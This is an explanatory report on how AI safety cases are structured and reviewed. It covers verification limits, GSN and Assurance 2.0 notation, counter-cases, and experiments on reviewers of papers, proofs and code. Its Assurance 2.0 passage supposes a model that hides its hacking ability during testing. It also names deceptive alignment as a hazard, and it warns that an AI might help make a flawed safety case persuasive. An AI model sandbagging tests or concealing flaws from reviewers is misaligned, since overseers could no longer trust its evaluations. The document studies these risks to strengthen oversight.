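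For language models, *BEAVER* (2025) can prove limits on the probability that a response has some property, but only for one prompt at a time. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains why this does not extend to all prompts. A tool that uses no information about the inside of a model may have to try every prompt. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token prompts.

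Proofs of a different kind already exist for models with up to 13 billion parameters. *Sable* (2026) cites earlier work that produced a cryptographic proof of a language model's output in under fifteen minutes. Such a proof can show which model produced an answer, but not whether that model is safe. It could remove one assumption from the trusted base of the six-line case, that the M in the test is the M on the website.

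Short proofs of accuracy over all inputs exist only for toy networks that perform a single mathematical task. Developers rarely publish the size of their best models, but a model with a trillion parameters would be about 7,000 times as large as VGG-16 and 120 million times as large as the four-number networks.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes that developers of sufficiently risky or capable systems should have to provide strong guarantees of safety. In its approach, a world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model. A small program might be able to check the proof, but the world model and the specification would be in the trusted base.

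One objection is that nobody can write down what "safe" means or model the world well enough. To prove that M will never help anyone break into a company network, somebody would have to model the networks, the attackers and the people who answer the phones. If they left out a way in, the proof would still be valid, but M could be dangerous.

One reply is that a guarantee need not cover everything. The specification can list particular harms, the world model can allow for uncertainty, and the proof can bound the probability of harm rather than rule it out. Engineers already rely on imperfect models when they certify bridges and aircraft. The proposal's supporters also think that systems with such guarantees could remain competitive with AI that has none.

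The reply is strongest for narrow tasks. One set of problems in the verification competition involves neural networks that predict settings for an electricity grid. Engineers can state the limits on power lines, generators and voltages exactly, so a tool can check how far a neural network's predictions might exceed them. But the team that proposed the problems says the changes in demand it tests do not exactly match physical laws.

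Language is much harder to specify. Another set of problems in the competition uses a small network that recognises when someone is asking a chatbot whether it is human. A language model first turns each question into a list of 30 numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. The proposers generated rewordings of each question and drew a box around the resulting points. A tool can prove that the network gives the right answer everywhere in the box, but nobody has proved that a new wording of the question will fall inside it.

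## How assurance cases are laid out, and what the layout saves

Most claims in a safety case are too loosely worded for a verification tool, so people have to judge them. Since the 1990s, safety engineers have tried to make judging them easier by drawing the argument as a diagram, with a box for each claim and lines to whatever supports it. The two main notations are Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which began at the University of York, and Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE). Feakins and colleagues cite a 2014 figure that three-quarters of UK military aircraft had a safety case in GSN.

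### One case in two notations

The rules for GSN are in SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). SCSC is the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British engineering body. In GSN a claim is a "goal" and an item of evidence is a "solution". The six-line case for the model M would look like this, from top to bottom:

1. A rectangle contains the top goal, that M is safe enough to offer to the public through a website for the next twelve months. A hollow-headed arrow leads from it to a box of context, which describes the website.
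2. A solid-headed arrow leads from the top goal to a parallelogram with the strategy: "argue about M as it is now, then about M as others may improve it".
3. Two solid arrows lead from the strategy to two more goals. One is that M cannot break into a well-defended company network, and the other is that nobody will make M much better at this within twelve months.
4. A solid arrow leads from each of these goals to a circle. One circle refers to the record of 200 attempts, and the other to the staff's forecast.
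5. An oval marked "A", attached to the goal about the network, contains an assumption that the company does not try to prove, which is that the record is accurate.

In CAE, the goals become claims and the solutions become evidence. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) also draws an argument box between each claim and whatever supports it, explaining why the support is enough. M's case needs three of these boxes, one for line 6 and one for each of the two steps that the company never wrote down. GSN lets an author draw an arrow directly from a goal to a solution, so these gaps are easier to miss.

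In both notations, line 6 still wrongly generalizes from well-defended networks to all networks, but the two claims are now an inch apart on one sheet, so a reader can compare them more easily.

SCSC recommends reviewing a diagram in stages. The reviewer first checks the wording, then whether everything connects, and then whether any missing context makes the argument unclear. The reviewer then judges whether the argument is any good, and finally audits the evidence. Software can do some of the early checks, but the later ones need somebody who knows the subject, because the problem may be a fact that the case leaves out. In SCSC's example, an argument concludes that a driver must be breaking the speed limit because the vehicle is travelling at 80 mph, but it leaves out that the road is private.

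### Modules and contracts

Engineers divide a large case into modules, which different people can write and review. Each module has an interface that lists the claims it establishes for other modules to use, the claims it needs other modules to support, and the assumptions behind them. A contract explains why a claim from one module is enough to support a claim in another.

Suppose the company expands M's case to 211 elements, counting every box as one, and divides it like this:

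| Part of the case | Elements | Elements the top-level reader reads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top level | 8 | 8 |
| Testing module: M cannot break into a well-defended network | 90 | 5 |
| Forecast module: nobody will make M much better at this | 40 | 4 |
| Website module: the M on the website is the M in the test | 70 | 4 |
| Three contracts | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 211 | 24 |

The company delegates the other 187 elements to specialists. From each module, the top-level reader sees one claim and its assumptions. Ten assumptions cross between modules in this way:

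- Testing: a well-defended network is one whose owner installs every update within 30 days; the practice network resembles real ones; M did its best; each attempt lasted ten hours.
- Forecast: nobody steals M; the company gives M no new tools; earlier models are a good guide to how much M will improve.
- Website: people can reach M only through the website; the company does not alter M during the year; a session lasts at most 24 hours.

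To see whether the modules fit together, the reader compares each assumption with those from the other modules. That makes 4 × 3 + 4 × 3 + 3 × 3 = 33 pairs, which take five and a half hours at ten minutes each. Comparing every pair among the 211 elements would take about 3,700 hours. The reader would notice that testers gave M ten hours to break in, while criminals using the website get 24. The 30-day rule should also remind the reader of the small clinic that never updates its server.

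This works only if the interface is complete. *Safety Case Composition Using Contracts* (Fenn, Hawkins and colleagues) describes a problem from a modular safety case that a group of aerospace companies wrote for an aircraft system. One module needed the computer's architecture to prevent unwanted communication between applications. Another claimed that the architecture keeps applications in separate partitions, which seems to meet that need. But in the paper's simplified version of the second module, a note further down limits the argument to partitions p and q. Unless somebody finds that limit and copies it into the contract, a reader will assume that the claim covers every partition.

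So somebody who has read all 90 elements of the testing module has to write its interface, and the top-level reader has to trust that person. SCSC also lets authors keep the inside of a module private, for simplicity or to protect intellectual property, and then the reader cannot look for missing limits.

Even complete interfaces are hard to compare. Fenn and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect the assumptions of independently written modules to match. The architecture module might depend on operating modes that the applications module's writers have never heard of. Someone then has to show that all the assumptions can be true together, and that the supporting claim holds wherever the other module needs it. Fenn and colleagues first recorded contracts in tables, but the tables had no room for the reasoning, so they proposed drawing contracts in GSN. The current standard includes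 a notation for this. Fenn and colleagues left comparing assumptions for further work.

### Assurance 2.0

Assurance 2.0 is a stricter form of CAE. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, allow only five kinds of step:

- Concretion makes a vague claim precise, for example by replacing "safe enough" with a limit on the chance of harm.
- Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about another, such as the M in the test and the M on the website.
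- Decomposition splits a claim into parts, such as one for each hazard.
- Calculation works out a claim from the values in other claims.
- Evidence incorporation connects evidence to a claim about what somebody measured.

Each step must be deductive, meaning that if the lower claims are true, the upper one has to be true as well. In many real safety cases the lower claims only make the upper one likely. Bloomfield and Rushby deal with this by adding a side claim, which states whatever else the step needs:

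(side claim and lower claims) → upper claim

If an engineer argues that a system is safe by taking each hazard in turn, the side claim is that the list includes every hazard and that the engineer has also considered them in combination. For line 6 of M's case, the side claim would be the axiom missing from the Lean version, that nobody will use M against a badly defended network.

SCSC disagrees about deduction. It regards assurance arguments as generally inductive, meaning that true premises make the conclusion only probable, and it warns reviewers against seeking an unattainable deductive argument. Bloomfield and Rushby answer that any gap in a step may hide a safety flaw. Their rule seems worth following, but it moves the doubt into the side claim without reducing it, because "we have found every hazard" is just as hard to establish there.

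They also require two steps between evidence and a useful claim. The first is a claim about what somebody measured, for example that M failed 200 attempts. The second is a claim about what this means, for example that M cannot break into a well-defended network. The first claim should be that a system passed N tests in a row and never failed any other test, because almost any system will eventually pass N tests if nobody counts the failures.

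Evidence should also be surprising if the claim is false. One measure that Bloomfield and Rushby discuss is

(P(E | C) − P(E | not C)) / (P(E | C) + P(E | not C)),

where C is the claim and E is the evidence. If M can't break into the network, it is certain to fail all 200 attempts. Suppose that if M can break in, there is a one in ten chance that it would hide this throughout the test, and that otherwise it would succeed at least once. The measure is then (1 − 0.1) / (1 + 0.1), or about 0.8. If M would certainly hide its ability, the measure is zero and the 200 attempts are worthless as evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly recommend thinking this through informally, without numbers.

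A reader can save the most time from ready-made arguments, called theories, about standard topics, such as why a certain kind of testing shows that a program has no unreachable code. Specialists check a theory once, and readers of later cases need only check that it applies. Frontier AI has few established theories, though Feakins and colleagues report growing interest in patterns of argument for language models.

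Assurance 2.0 also records doubts, called defeaters, which anyone can attach to any part of the case. Until somebody resolves a defeater, the claim it affects counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on that claim. The developer can resolve a defeater by showing that it is wrong, changing the argument or the system, or accepting it as a residual doubt too small to affect the decision. Resolved defeaters can stay in the case for later reviewers who have the same worry. Barrett and colleagues apply the rule about unresolved defeaters to frontier AI, so the top-level claim of the cyberattack template they studied has no support until somebody resolves its defeaters.

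Software called Clarissa/ASCE can find unsupported claims and check that the whole case connects. It does not interpret the claims, and it treats each step as sound until a person objects. A step that nobody has read therefore looks the same as one that several experts have approved. That is a serious weakness if reviewers divide the work and nobody tracks who read what.

The last requirement is that the case be indefeasible, which means that reviewers are confident no credible doubt remains that could change the decision. Some doubts may remain, but somebody must have identified them and decided that they don't matter. A reader can check whether the developer has dealt with every recorded doubt, but reading the case can't show that none were missed, so the reader also has to judge how hard people looked. Bloomfield and Rushby wrote mainly about systems such as flight controls, and they think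 justified confidence requires a nearly complete understanding of how a system works, which nobody has for a large language model.

Under these rules, M's six lines become at least 15: three claims, two items of evidence, two claims about what the company measured, five steps and three side claims. Three defeaters, each with a one-line answer, add six more, which brings the total to 21. The table shows how each feature changes what the reader has to do.

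| Feature | Effect on the reader's work |
| --- | --- |
| Five kinds of step | shorter, because there are fewer forms of reasoning to learn |
| Reusable theories | shorter, if the reader trusts whoever checked them |
| Automatic check of connections | shorter |
| Side claims | longer, by up to one claim per step |
| Separate claims for a measurement and its meaning | longer, by a claim and a step for each item of evidence |
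| Recorded defeaters | longer at first, but shorter for later reviewers with the same doubts |
| No credible doubt left | longer, with no fixed limit |

### Whether the layout helps reviewers

SCSC expects GSN to improve comprehension and help people agree sooner about an argument, but it offers no test data for either benefit. *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, by Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, gives some evidence about how reviewers read real cases. Two of the researchers separately looked for bad reasoning in three published safety cases.

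| Subject of the case | What they read | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Distinct fallacies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reducing the vertical distance between aircraft over Europe | 9 pages of GSN | 15 | 18 | 29 |
| Storing radioactive waste in Swiss clay | 22 pages of prose | 3, one later withdrawn | 0 | 2 |
| Managing European airspace as a whole | 2 pages of GSN | 10 | 8 | 14 |

A clearly drawn argument can still be bad. In the first case, four statements supported the claim that the design of the flight crews' training was valid, but only one concerned validity. The other three were only statements that somebody had specified parts of the training. In the whole-airspace case, one argument was that the airspace is safe because each region is safe. Both reviewers noticed that this left out aircraft passing from one region's controllers to the next. Greenwell and colleagues call this mistake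 fallacious composition, and it is the one that reviewers are least likely to find if each checks only one region.

The table can't show that prose is better than diagrams, because the cases had different subjects and authors, the two on airspace were preliminary, and a diagram may make bad reasoning easier to see. Greenwell and colleagues did not set out to compare the formats. To do that, somebody would have to plant the same faults in a diagram and a prose version of the same case, give each version to different reviewers, and count the faults they found.

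The reviewers also found different problems. In the first case, only four of the 29 fallacies were on both lists, partly because reviewer B marked every repeat of one bad inference while A stopped after the first few. But each also marked two passages as ambiguous or misleading, with no overlap. In the two pages of the whole-airspace case, one reviewer found 10 fallacies and the other found 8, again with four in common. If the reviewers worked independently and all the fallacies were equally easy to find, the likely total was 10 × 8 / 4 = 20, including about six that both reviewers missed.

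Greenwell and colleagues then compiled a list of 33 fallacies, in eight groups, for reviewers with no training in logic, and planned controlled trials of whether it helps. Reviewing was not much more systematic ten years later, when Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues (2016), in *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, described it as manual work for expensive experts. Gohar and Hunter (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, sorted defeaters into seven categories because people still had no structured way to search for them.

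Practitioners think well of safety cases, but their opinion is weak evidence that the diagrams help anyone find mistakes. Buhl and colleagues note that the nature of risk makes good evidence hard to produce. It would be difficult to measure whether safety cases prevent rare accidents, though an experiment could test whether the diagrams help people find planted faults without needing any accidents.

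### Writing the case against

Buhl and colleagues cite critics of safety cases, including Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT who studies accidents. She objects that a case written to show safety invites confirmation bias, because people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to notice evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. This bias is hard to find by checking an argument step by step. Greenwell and colleagues left wishful thinking off their list of fallacies because authors are very unlikely to put it in a safety argument explicitly.

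Bloomfield and Rushby accept that confirmation bias is a natural concern. Outside reviewers help, but they tend to take part only occasionally and towards the end. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore suggest a counter-case, in which a separate team argues that the top-level claim is false. The team can attack the developer's claims directly and try to revive the defeaters that the developer says it has dealt with.

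A successful counter-case can be short, because one strong defeater is enough. A team that used M to break into a clinic's network could describe how in a page, and the person deciding on the release could understand it in minutes. An unsuccessful counter-case is harder to interpret, because M may be safe, or the team may have lacked time or skill, or been unwilling to embarrass its colleagues. The team has the same role as Bob in a debate, so its ability and motives become part of the trusted base.

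Bloomfield and Rushby noted in 2020 that a fully independent team might raise irrelevant objections, and that they had not yet evaluated the method. Feakins and colleagues report that the UK Ministry of Defence considered and rejected a similar idea, the risk case, which argues that a system is dangerous. Risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases, and Feakins and colleagues object when AI researchers recommend that reviewers read the two side by side. Even so, a counter-case seems the most direct answer to Leveson, since it gives somebody a reason to look for evidence the developer would rather not find.

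### What AI safety cases have left out

Feakins and colleagues argue that AI researchers have borrowed the name and notation of safety cases but left out much of the work behind them. In established industries, engineers start on a safety case before they build the system. They list the hazards and estimate how likely and how severe each one is. They then remove or reduce the hazards where they can, and someone takes responsibility for accepting the remaining risk. The safety case explains and justifies these decisions.

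AI safety cases mostly start with a finished model and use test results as evidence that it is safe to release. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aviation, where engineers test engines against bird strikes but rely mainly on decisions they made throughout the design. They also find the treatment of hazards inconsistent. One influential framework covers only harms on the scale of billions of dollars or thousands of deaths, so it is unclear when a fault such as a badly specified goal would count as a hazard.

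Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that a system known only to have run for n hours without failing has about a 50% chance of running for another n hours without failing. By the same reasoning, M's 200 failed attempts give only about an even chance that the next 200 will fail too. Airliners must have less than about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, and showing this by tests alone would take about 115,000 years. Regulators can approve an aircraft much sooner because its design gives them reason to expect very few faults. If they are 95% confident that it has no critical faults, n hours without a failure make another 10n failure-free hours likely.

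Feakins and colleagues sketch an AI safety case in GSN that covers more of a model's life. Its top goal is that the system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Two example hazards sit below it: deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The argument for each hazard covers development, deployment and the period after deployment. For the weapons hazard, a developer might explain that it could not remove all the dangerous material from the training data, so it trained the model to refuse requests and added further safeguards. It would also record that it had accepted a side effect of this training, which can make a model more inclined to flatter its users.

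This would give the reader more to check. With three stages, two hazards make six lines of argument and ten would make thirty, and the reader would still need a reason to believe the list of hazards was complete. The extra record would also justify less confidence than it does in aviation. An engineer can calculate how a thicker part changes the strength of a wing, but nobody can calculate as accurately how removing documents from the training data changes a model's behavior. Feakins and colleagues expect many of safety engineering's quantitative methods to work poorly for frontier AI for similar reasons. AI developers therefore have to rely on tests more than aircraft makers do, even if they keep a full record of how they built the model.

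## Experiments with expert reviewers

A good layout can put two claims side by side, but a reviewer still has to hold both in mind and notice that they are inconsistent. Psychologists have measured how much people can hold in mind at once. Other researchers have given experts a paper, a proof or some code and recorded how well they judged it. These experiments did not use safety cases, but their participants did much the same work.

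### How much a person can keep in mind

Working memory holds a small amount of information while people use it. In *The Magical Mystery Four*, the psychologist Nelson Cowan puts its central limit at three to five meaningful items for young adults. People often manage about seven because they group items and draw on what they already know. *Real-time learning of predictive recognition categories that chunk sequences of items* gives a limit of about four when experimenters keep both to a minimum. Psychologists still disagree about the number. In *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024) ran five experiments to compare Cowan's limit of four with a rival theory's limit of seven.

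Four items can hold a lot of information, because people combine small items into larger ones. *The Emergence of Miller's Magic Number on a Sparse Distributed Memory* (Linhares, Chada and Aranha, 2011) gives the example of reading, where strokes make up letters, letters make up words, and words make up phrases and paragraphs. A security engineer can likewise treat "a well-defended company network" as one item, while a newcomer has to think separately about updates, passwords and firewalls. But an expert who no longer thinks about what that phrase contains could easily overlook the mistake that the phrase hid in the six-line case for the model M.

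Reviewers also have to relate items to one another. In *How many variables can humans process* (2005), Halford, Baker and colleagues tested this with graphs of statistical interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on others. For example, a new tool might raise M's success rate against a clinic's network from 5% to 10% in 10-hour sessions, and from 10% to 40% in 24-hour sessions. The tool adds 5 points in the short sessions and 30 in the long ones, so the two-way interaction is 25 points. A three-way interaction compares that 25 with the same figure for a better-defended network. Adding a fourth variable, such as the attacker's skill, gives 16 success rates to compare, and a fifth gives 32.

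Accuracy and speed fell significantly between three-way and four-way interactions, and on a five-way interaction the participants did no better than chance. They were academics used to interpreting this kind of data, according to a press release quoted in the blog post *You can handle four variables at a time* (2005). Their confidence fell too, so they seem to have known that they were struggling.

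Halford and colleagues chose interactions because they are hard to split into smaller tasks. But someone with a pencil and a table of all 32 success rates could work out the five-way interaction with 31 subtractions, thinking about only two numbers at a time. The experiment therefore doesn't show that five variables are too many for an expert with notes and plenty of time. Notes only help, though, if the expert knows which five variables to put in the table, and a safety case may mention them in five different chapters.

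Comparing the assumptions of M's three modules in pairs is well within anyone's limit. But if a problem arises only when three of the ten assumptions combine, a reviewer would have to check the 114 sets of three that involve more than one module, which would take 19 hours at ten minutes each.

In a release about Halford's study, the University of Queensland (2005) warned that an overloaded worker may simplify a task in a way that leaves something out. The risk is greatest under time pressure and when circumstances combine in unusual ways. A hurried reviewer of a safety case might confirm that there is some evidence for every hazard without asking whether two hazards could occur together.

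### Planted errors in medical papers

Journals ask experts to review papers before publication. Researchers can test these reviewers by adding mistakes to a paper and counting how many they report. In a trial published in 1998, Fiona Godlee of the medical journal *BMJ* and two colleagues added eight weaknesses to a paper that the journal had accepted. They sent it to 420 reviewers and got 221 reports, which each commented on two of the weaknesses on average. Smith (1997), the journal's editor, reported in *Peer review* that no reviewer found more than five and that 16% found none.

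Godlee's team mainly wanted to know whether reviewers would do better if they did not know who the authors were, or if they had to sign their reports. Neither made a significant difference to how many weaknesses the reviewers found. One group of reviewers did not know it was in an experiment, and its results were not significantly different either.

Also in 1998, William Baxt and colleagues reported a similar test at the journal *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. They wrote a fictitious paper with 10 major and 13 minor errors and had about 200 people review it. The reviewers found roughly a third of the major errors, and 68% of them did not notice that the paper's results did not support its conclusions.

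In the largest of these studies, *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues sent 607 *BMJ* reviewers three papers over several months. Each paper contained nine major and five minor errors. Between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on the failings of peer review.

| Study | Planted errors | Average found |
| --- | --- | --- |
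| Godlee and colleagues | 8 | 2 (25%) |
| Baxt and colleagues | 10 major | about a third |
| Schroter and colleagues, first paper | 9 major | 2.58 (29%) |
| Schroter and colleagues, second paper | 9 major | 2.71 (30%) |
| Schroter and colleagues, third paper | 9 major | 3.0 (33%) |

Some reviewers probably noticed more flaws than they reported. Trisha Greenhalgh, now a professor at Oxford, was a reviewer in Godlee's trial. In a letter to *Times Higher Education*, she recalled telling the journal that the paper had several fatal flaws, listing three of them, and offering to look more closely if the editors wanted a fuller list, but they never asked for one. She suspected that many other reviewers had also done just enough to justify rejecting the paper and then gone back to work.

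Stopping early once there is reason to reject would be a sensible way to review a safety case too, but it can't explain all the missed errors. In the study by Schroter and colleagues, reviewers who did not recommend rejection had no such reason to stop early, and they found fewer errors than those who recommended it. Reviewers most often caught biased randomisation, where the method of assigning participants to groups favours one of them. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection reported this error, compared with less than 40% of those who did not.

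The papers were poor enough that reviewers should have rejected them. Among reviewers without training, 76% recommended rejecting the second paper, so about one in four would have let it continue in some form. This result is better than the error counts suggest, but it is still worrying for a safety case, where the reviewer's decision matters more than the number of faults they find.

### Training and extra reviewers

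Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, used the same trial to test whether training helps. One group of reviewers attended a full-day workshop, another got a package of exercises to do at home, and a third got no training. On the next paper, the workshop group found an average of 2.96 of the nine major errors, the home-study group 3.14 and the untrained group 2.13. About six months after the training, the averages were 3.18, 3.37 and 2.71, and the differences were no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for how well reviewers had done at the start.

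About four in five of the trained reviewers had expected their reviews to improve. Their reviews did improve for a while, but even then the reviewers missed about two-thirds of the major errors. Training also made them more likely to recommend rejection. Every paper in the trial deserved rejection, so the trial can't show whether training improved their judgment or only made them harsher.

Other attempts to improve peer review have done no better. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled four trials with 616 reviewers and found that training had no effect on the quality of their reports, although the results varied widely between trials. In a four-year study, *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality*, Houry, Green and Callaham (2012) paired randomly chosen new reviewers with an experienced one for their first three papers. The mentored reviewers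 wrote no better reviews than the new reviewers without mentors.

Adding reviewers might work better than training them. If each reviewer has a 29% chance of catching a particular error, and they work independently, three reviewers have a 64% chance of catching it between them and nine have a 95% chance. Reviews in the *BMJ* trial took a little under two hours on average, so nine would take about 17 hours in total, which is little time to spend on a decision to release an AI model.

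Some errors are much harder to find than others. If only one reviewer in twenty would notice an error, it would take 59 independent reviewers to have a 95% chance of catching it. If the error is in an assumption that everyone in the field shares, adding reviewers from that field won't help. Schroter and colleagues found that reviewers were especially likely to miss errors about the context of a study, and the mistake in M's case was much like these.

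### Mathematicians and short proofs

Unlike a medical paper, a proof gives the reader everything needed to check it, so one might expect experts to agree about short proofs, and they mostly do. Weber (2008), in *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof*, asked eight mathematicians to think aloud while they judged arguments about whole numbers. Four were student proofs of one simple fact, and four were at the level of an advanced undergraduate course. None of the mathematicians specialised in number theory, although three worked in areas that involve it.

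Seven of the eight first looked at the structure of an argument, such as whether it was a proof by contradiction and whether it made the right assumptions, and then checked it line by line. When one of them saw that a student had assumed the conclusion, he rejected the argument without reading the rest in detail. The three specialists who divided up M's case never looked at the structure of its argument.

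Between them, the mathematicians judged 225 individual statements:

- They accepted 122 immediately and without comment.
- They rejected 20 and could not decide about six.
- They were unsure about the other 77 at first but convinced themselves, 15 times with a small proof, 33 times with informal reasoning, 19 times by trying examples and ten times in some other way.

In two cases, a mathematician checked a step with one example and moved on. One of these steps relied on the fact that 3ᵃ + 1 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 8, for every even number a. The mathematician tried only a = 2, which gives 10. The statement is true, but no mathematician would accept that example as a proof. Weber suggests that the mathematicians may have wanted only to be confident enough to keep reading. That is reasonable for a short argument, but not for one with hundreds of steps.

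The argument that caused the most disagreement was five lines long. It was meant to show that if n² is a multiple of 3, then n is too. Its main step went from n × n = 3x directly to the conclusion that n is a multiple of 3. This follows from a standard theorem, which says that a prime that divides a product must divide one of the factors, but the argument did not mention it. All eight mathematicians knew that the theorem would fill the gap. Five decided that the proof was invalid, two that it was valid, and one could not say without knowing what the student had already learned.

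They agreed about the mathematics but disagreed about how much an author may leave to the reader. Reviewers could disagree in the same way about the steps the company left out of M's case. One might consider them obvious, while another might consider them the weakest part of the argument.

Another argument in Weber's study came from a published article. Four mathematicians judged it valid, and the other four could not work out whether one of its steps was justified. All eight had at most 45 minutes for the four advanced arguments, and five of them got through only two. The four who were unsure might well have settled the question if they had had a week.

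Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, showed an argument in undergraduate calculus to a much larger group of 109 research mathematicians. They also disagreed substantially about whether it was a valid proof. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it, and those who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it. Most of those who had accepted it did not change their minds when the researchers showed them a reason that others had given for rejecting it.

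So pointing out a possible flaw does not always settle an argument, even in mathematics. Assurance 2.0 requires developers to resolve every recorded doubt, but reviewers with different standards may disagree about whether a doubt has been resolved. A company could then get its case approved by choosing a reviewer whose standards it meets, even if no one is careless or dishonest.

These disagreements may be less common for ordinary proofs. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments. The mathematicians disagreed about one that relied on a picture and one that relied on a computer, but they considered both unusual and knew that colleagues might judge them differently. Safety cases have less of a shared standard, and for AI, people are still arguing about what kinds of evidence should count.

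### Who wrote the argument

Who reviewers think the author is also influences them. In *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof*, researchers gave nine mathematicians six arguments and said that each came from either a student or a fellow mathematician. The mathematicians judged identical arguments differently depending on the supposed author. Four of the people in Weber's study said they would more readily assume a strange step was wrong if a student had written it, and would try harder to make sense of it if a colleague had.

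Giving a trusted author the benefit of the doubt saves time and is often right, but it also means reviewers may read a safety case from a company with a good reputation less critically than the same case from an unknown one. Hiding the company's name would be hard, and Godlee's trial gives little reason to think it would help. Reviewers who did not know the authors' names found no more errors than those who did, and their odds of recommending rejection were about half as high.

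Expertise also affects how people read, though not always in the same way. One mathematician in Weber's study relied on intuition in his own field but would check every step in an unfamiliar one. Another said he would work carefully through a proof in his own field but would probably just believe a published proof in an unfamiliar one. A generalist reading a long safety case could behave like either of them, and the finished review might look the same in both cases.

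Mathematics has another, slower safeguard. Greiffenhagen (2023), who studied how mathematicians review one another's proofs, reports that results become accepted if they hold up over time and other mathematicians use them. If a reviewer misses an error, somebody may find it years later when trying to build on the theorem. The company that wants to release M next month can't wait that long, and if its argument is wrong, people may find out from the harm M causes.

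### Code review and defects spread over several files

Programmers usually review one another's changes before adding them to a shared program. Each file in a change may look fine even though the files do not work together. For instance, one file might store a time limit in minutes while another reads the same number as hours. A reviewer has to see both files to notice the mistake. Researchers call this kind of mistake a delocalised defect.

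In 2019, Tobias Baum, Kurt Schneider and Alberto Bacchelli published an experiment on delocalised defects with 50 people, most of them professional developers. The researchers measured each participant's working memory and put extra defects into three changes to an open-source program, one small and two larger, which each participant reviewed. People with more working memory tended to find more of the delocalised defects, though the link was moderate and other factors also played a part. For other kinds of defect, there was almost no link.

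This fits the laboratory work on memory and is the most direct evidence here about dividing an argument. How much a reviewer can keep in mind seems to matter little for finding mistakes within one part, but more for finding mistakes between parts. Specialists can therefore check separate parts for internal mistakes. However, the people compared in the experiment also differed in other ways, so it does not prove that a larger working memory helped.

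Participants also found a larger share of the defects in the small change than in the larger ones. This seems to favour cutting a long argument into short pieces, but unlike a change that was small to begin with, a piece of a long argument can be missing what a reviewer needs to find a mistake. If the two files in the example go to different reviewers, each has an easier task, but neither can find the mistake because it only shows when the files are read together.

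The order in which people read also matters sometimes. In a 2022 study, Enrico Fregnan and colleagues examined 219,476 proposed changes to Java programs on GitHub. Reviewers wrote more comments on files near the top of the list, even when the researchers accounted for factors such as the number of lines added to each file. The researchers then asked 106 people to review code with two unrelated defects in different files, and varied which of the two files came first and which came last.

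For one of the defects, the position of its file made no difference. For the other, the odds of finding it were 64% lower when its file came last than when it came first. If half of the reviewers would find that defect in the first file, only about 26% would find it in the last. Baum and colleagues also tested whether some orders make reviewing more efficient, but their results were inconclusive. Several people reviewing the same safety case could still start at different chapters, which takes no extra effort and keeps the same chapter from always coming last.

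### From these experiments to safety cases

An example with made-up numbers shows what a company might gain and lose by dividing the work. A safety case has ten faults. Eight are visible within a single chapter, and two appear only when somebody compares chapters. One generalist who reads everything has a 25% chance of catching each fault, and so finds 2.5 on average. Four specialists who divide the chapters between them catch 60% of the faults within chapters, or 4.8 on average, but miss the two that appear only when chapters are compared.

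The specialists find almost twice as many faults, but the generalist has a 44% chance of finding at least one of the two faults that the specialists can't see. If either of those would overturn the top-level claim, the company needs the generalist as well. It shouldn't expect too much from one, though, since most of Baxt's reviewers had the whole paper and still failed to notice that the results did not support the conclusions.

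The studies of papers, proofs and code cannot provide measured values to replace these made-up numbers. Greenwell and colleagues compared two reviewers of real safety cases, but the cases had no planted faults, so the comparison could not give a success rate.

The experts in all these experiments worked quickly. A typical review in the *BMJ* trial took under two hours, and nobody in Weber's study spent more than twenty minutes on one proof. A reviewer with several weeks, access to the test records and the right to question the developer should do better, and a reviewer with help from an AI system might too. But a safety case can be many times longer than a medical paper, so the reviewer may spend the extra time reading it.

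Planted errors let researchers calculate a success rate, but they may not resemble the errors that survive in a finished safety case. A developer's own staff will already have corrected the mistakes they could see, so those that remain are likely to be harder to find, or to depend on an assumption that the staff and the reviewer share. Schroter and colleagues note that some of their reviewers recognised the papers as altered versions of published articles and so looked harder for errors.

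No one in these experiments tried to defend the errors, either. The *BMJ* researchers wanted to measure how many errors their reviewers would find, so they had no reason to surround them with reassuring evidence or answer objections in advance. A company that wants to release a model has a reason to make its safety case persuasive, and an AI system that helps write the case may be very good at persuasion. Reviewers who missed seven in ten errors in the experiments would probably miss more if someone were trying to hide them.

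## Experiments with debate, divided questions and machine critics

AI researchers have tested reviewers differently, by giving them arguments they could not check alone. In some experiments, each judge saw only one step of an argument. In others, the judge had not read the text the argument was about, or knew less than the AI system that was arguing. The researchers then gave the judge help, such as an opponent who argued back, and counted how often the judge reached the right answer.

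### One step per person

*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, by the research organisation Ought (2020), describes the closest thing to a test of dividing a safety case among reviewers. The experiment used Roger Ebert's film reviews. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then built an argument for the claim out of subclaims and short quotations, and another expert added quotations that counted against each step. Judges who had not read the review each saw a single step and estimated how likely it was to hold. At least four people judged every step, and an argument passed only if all its steps did.

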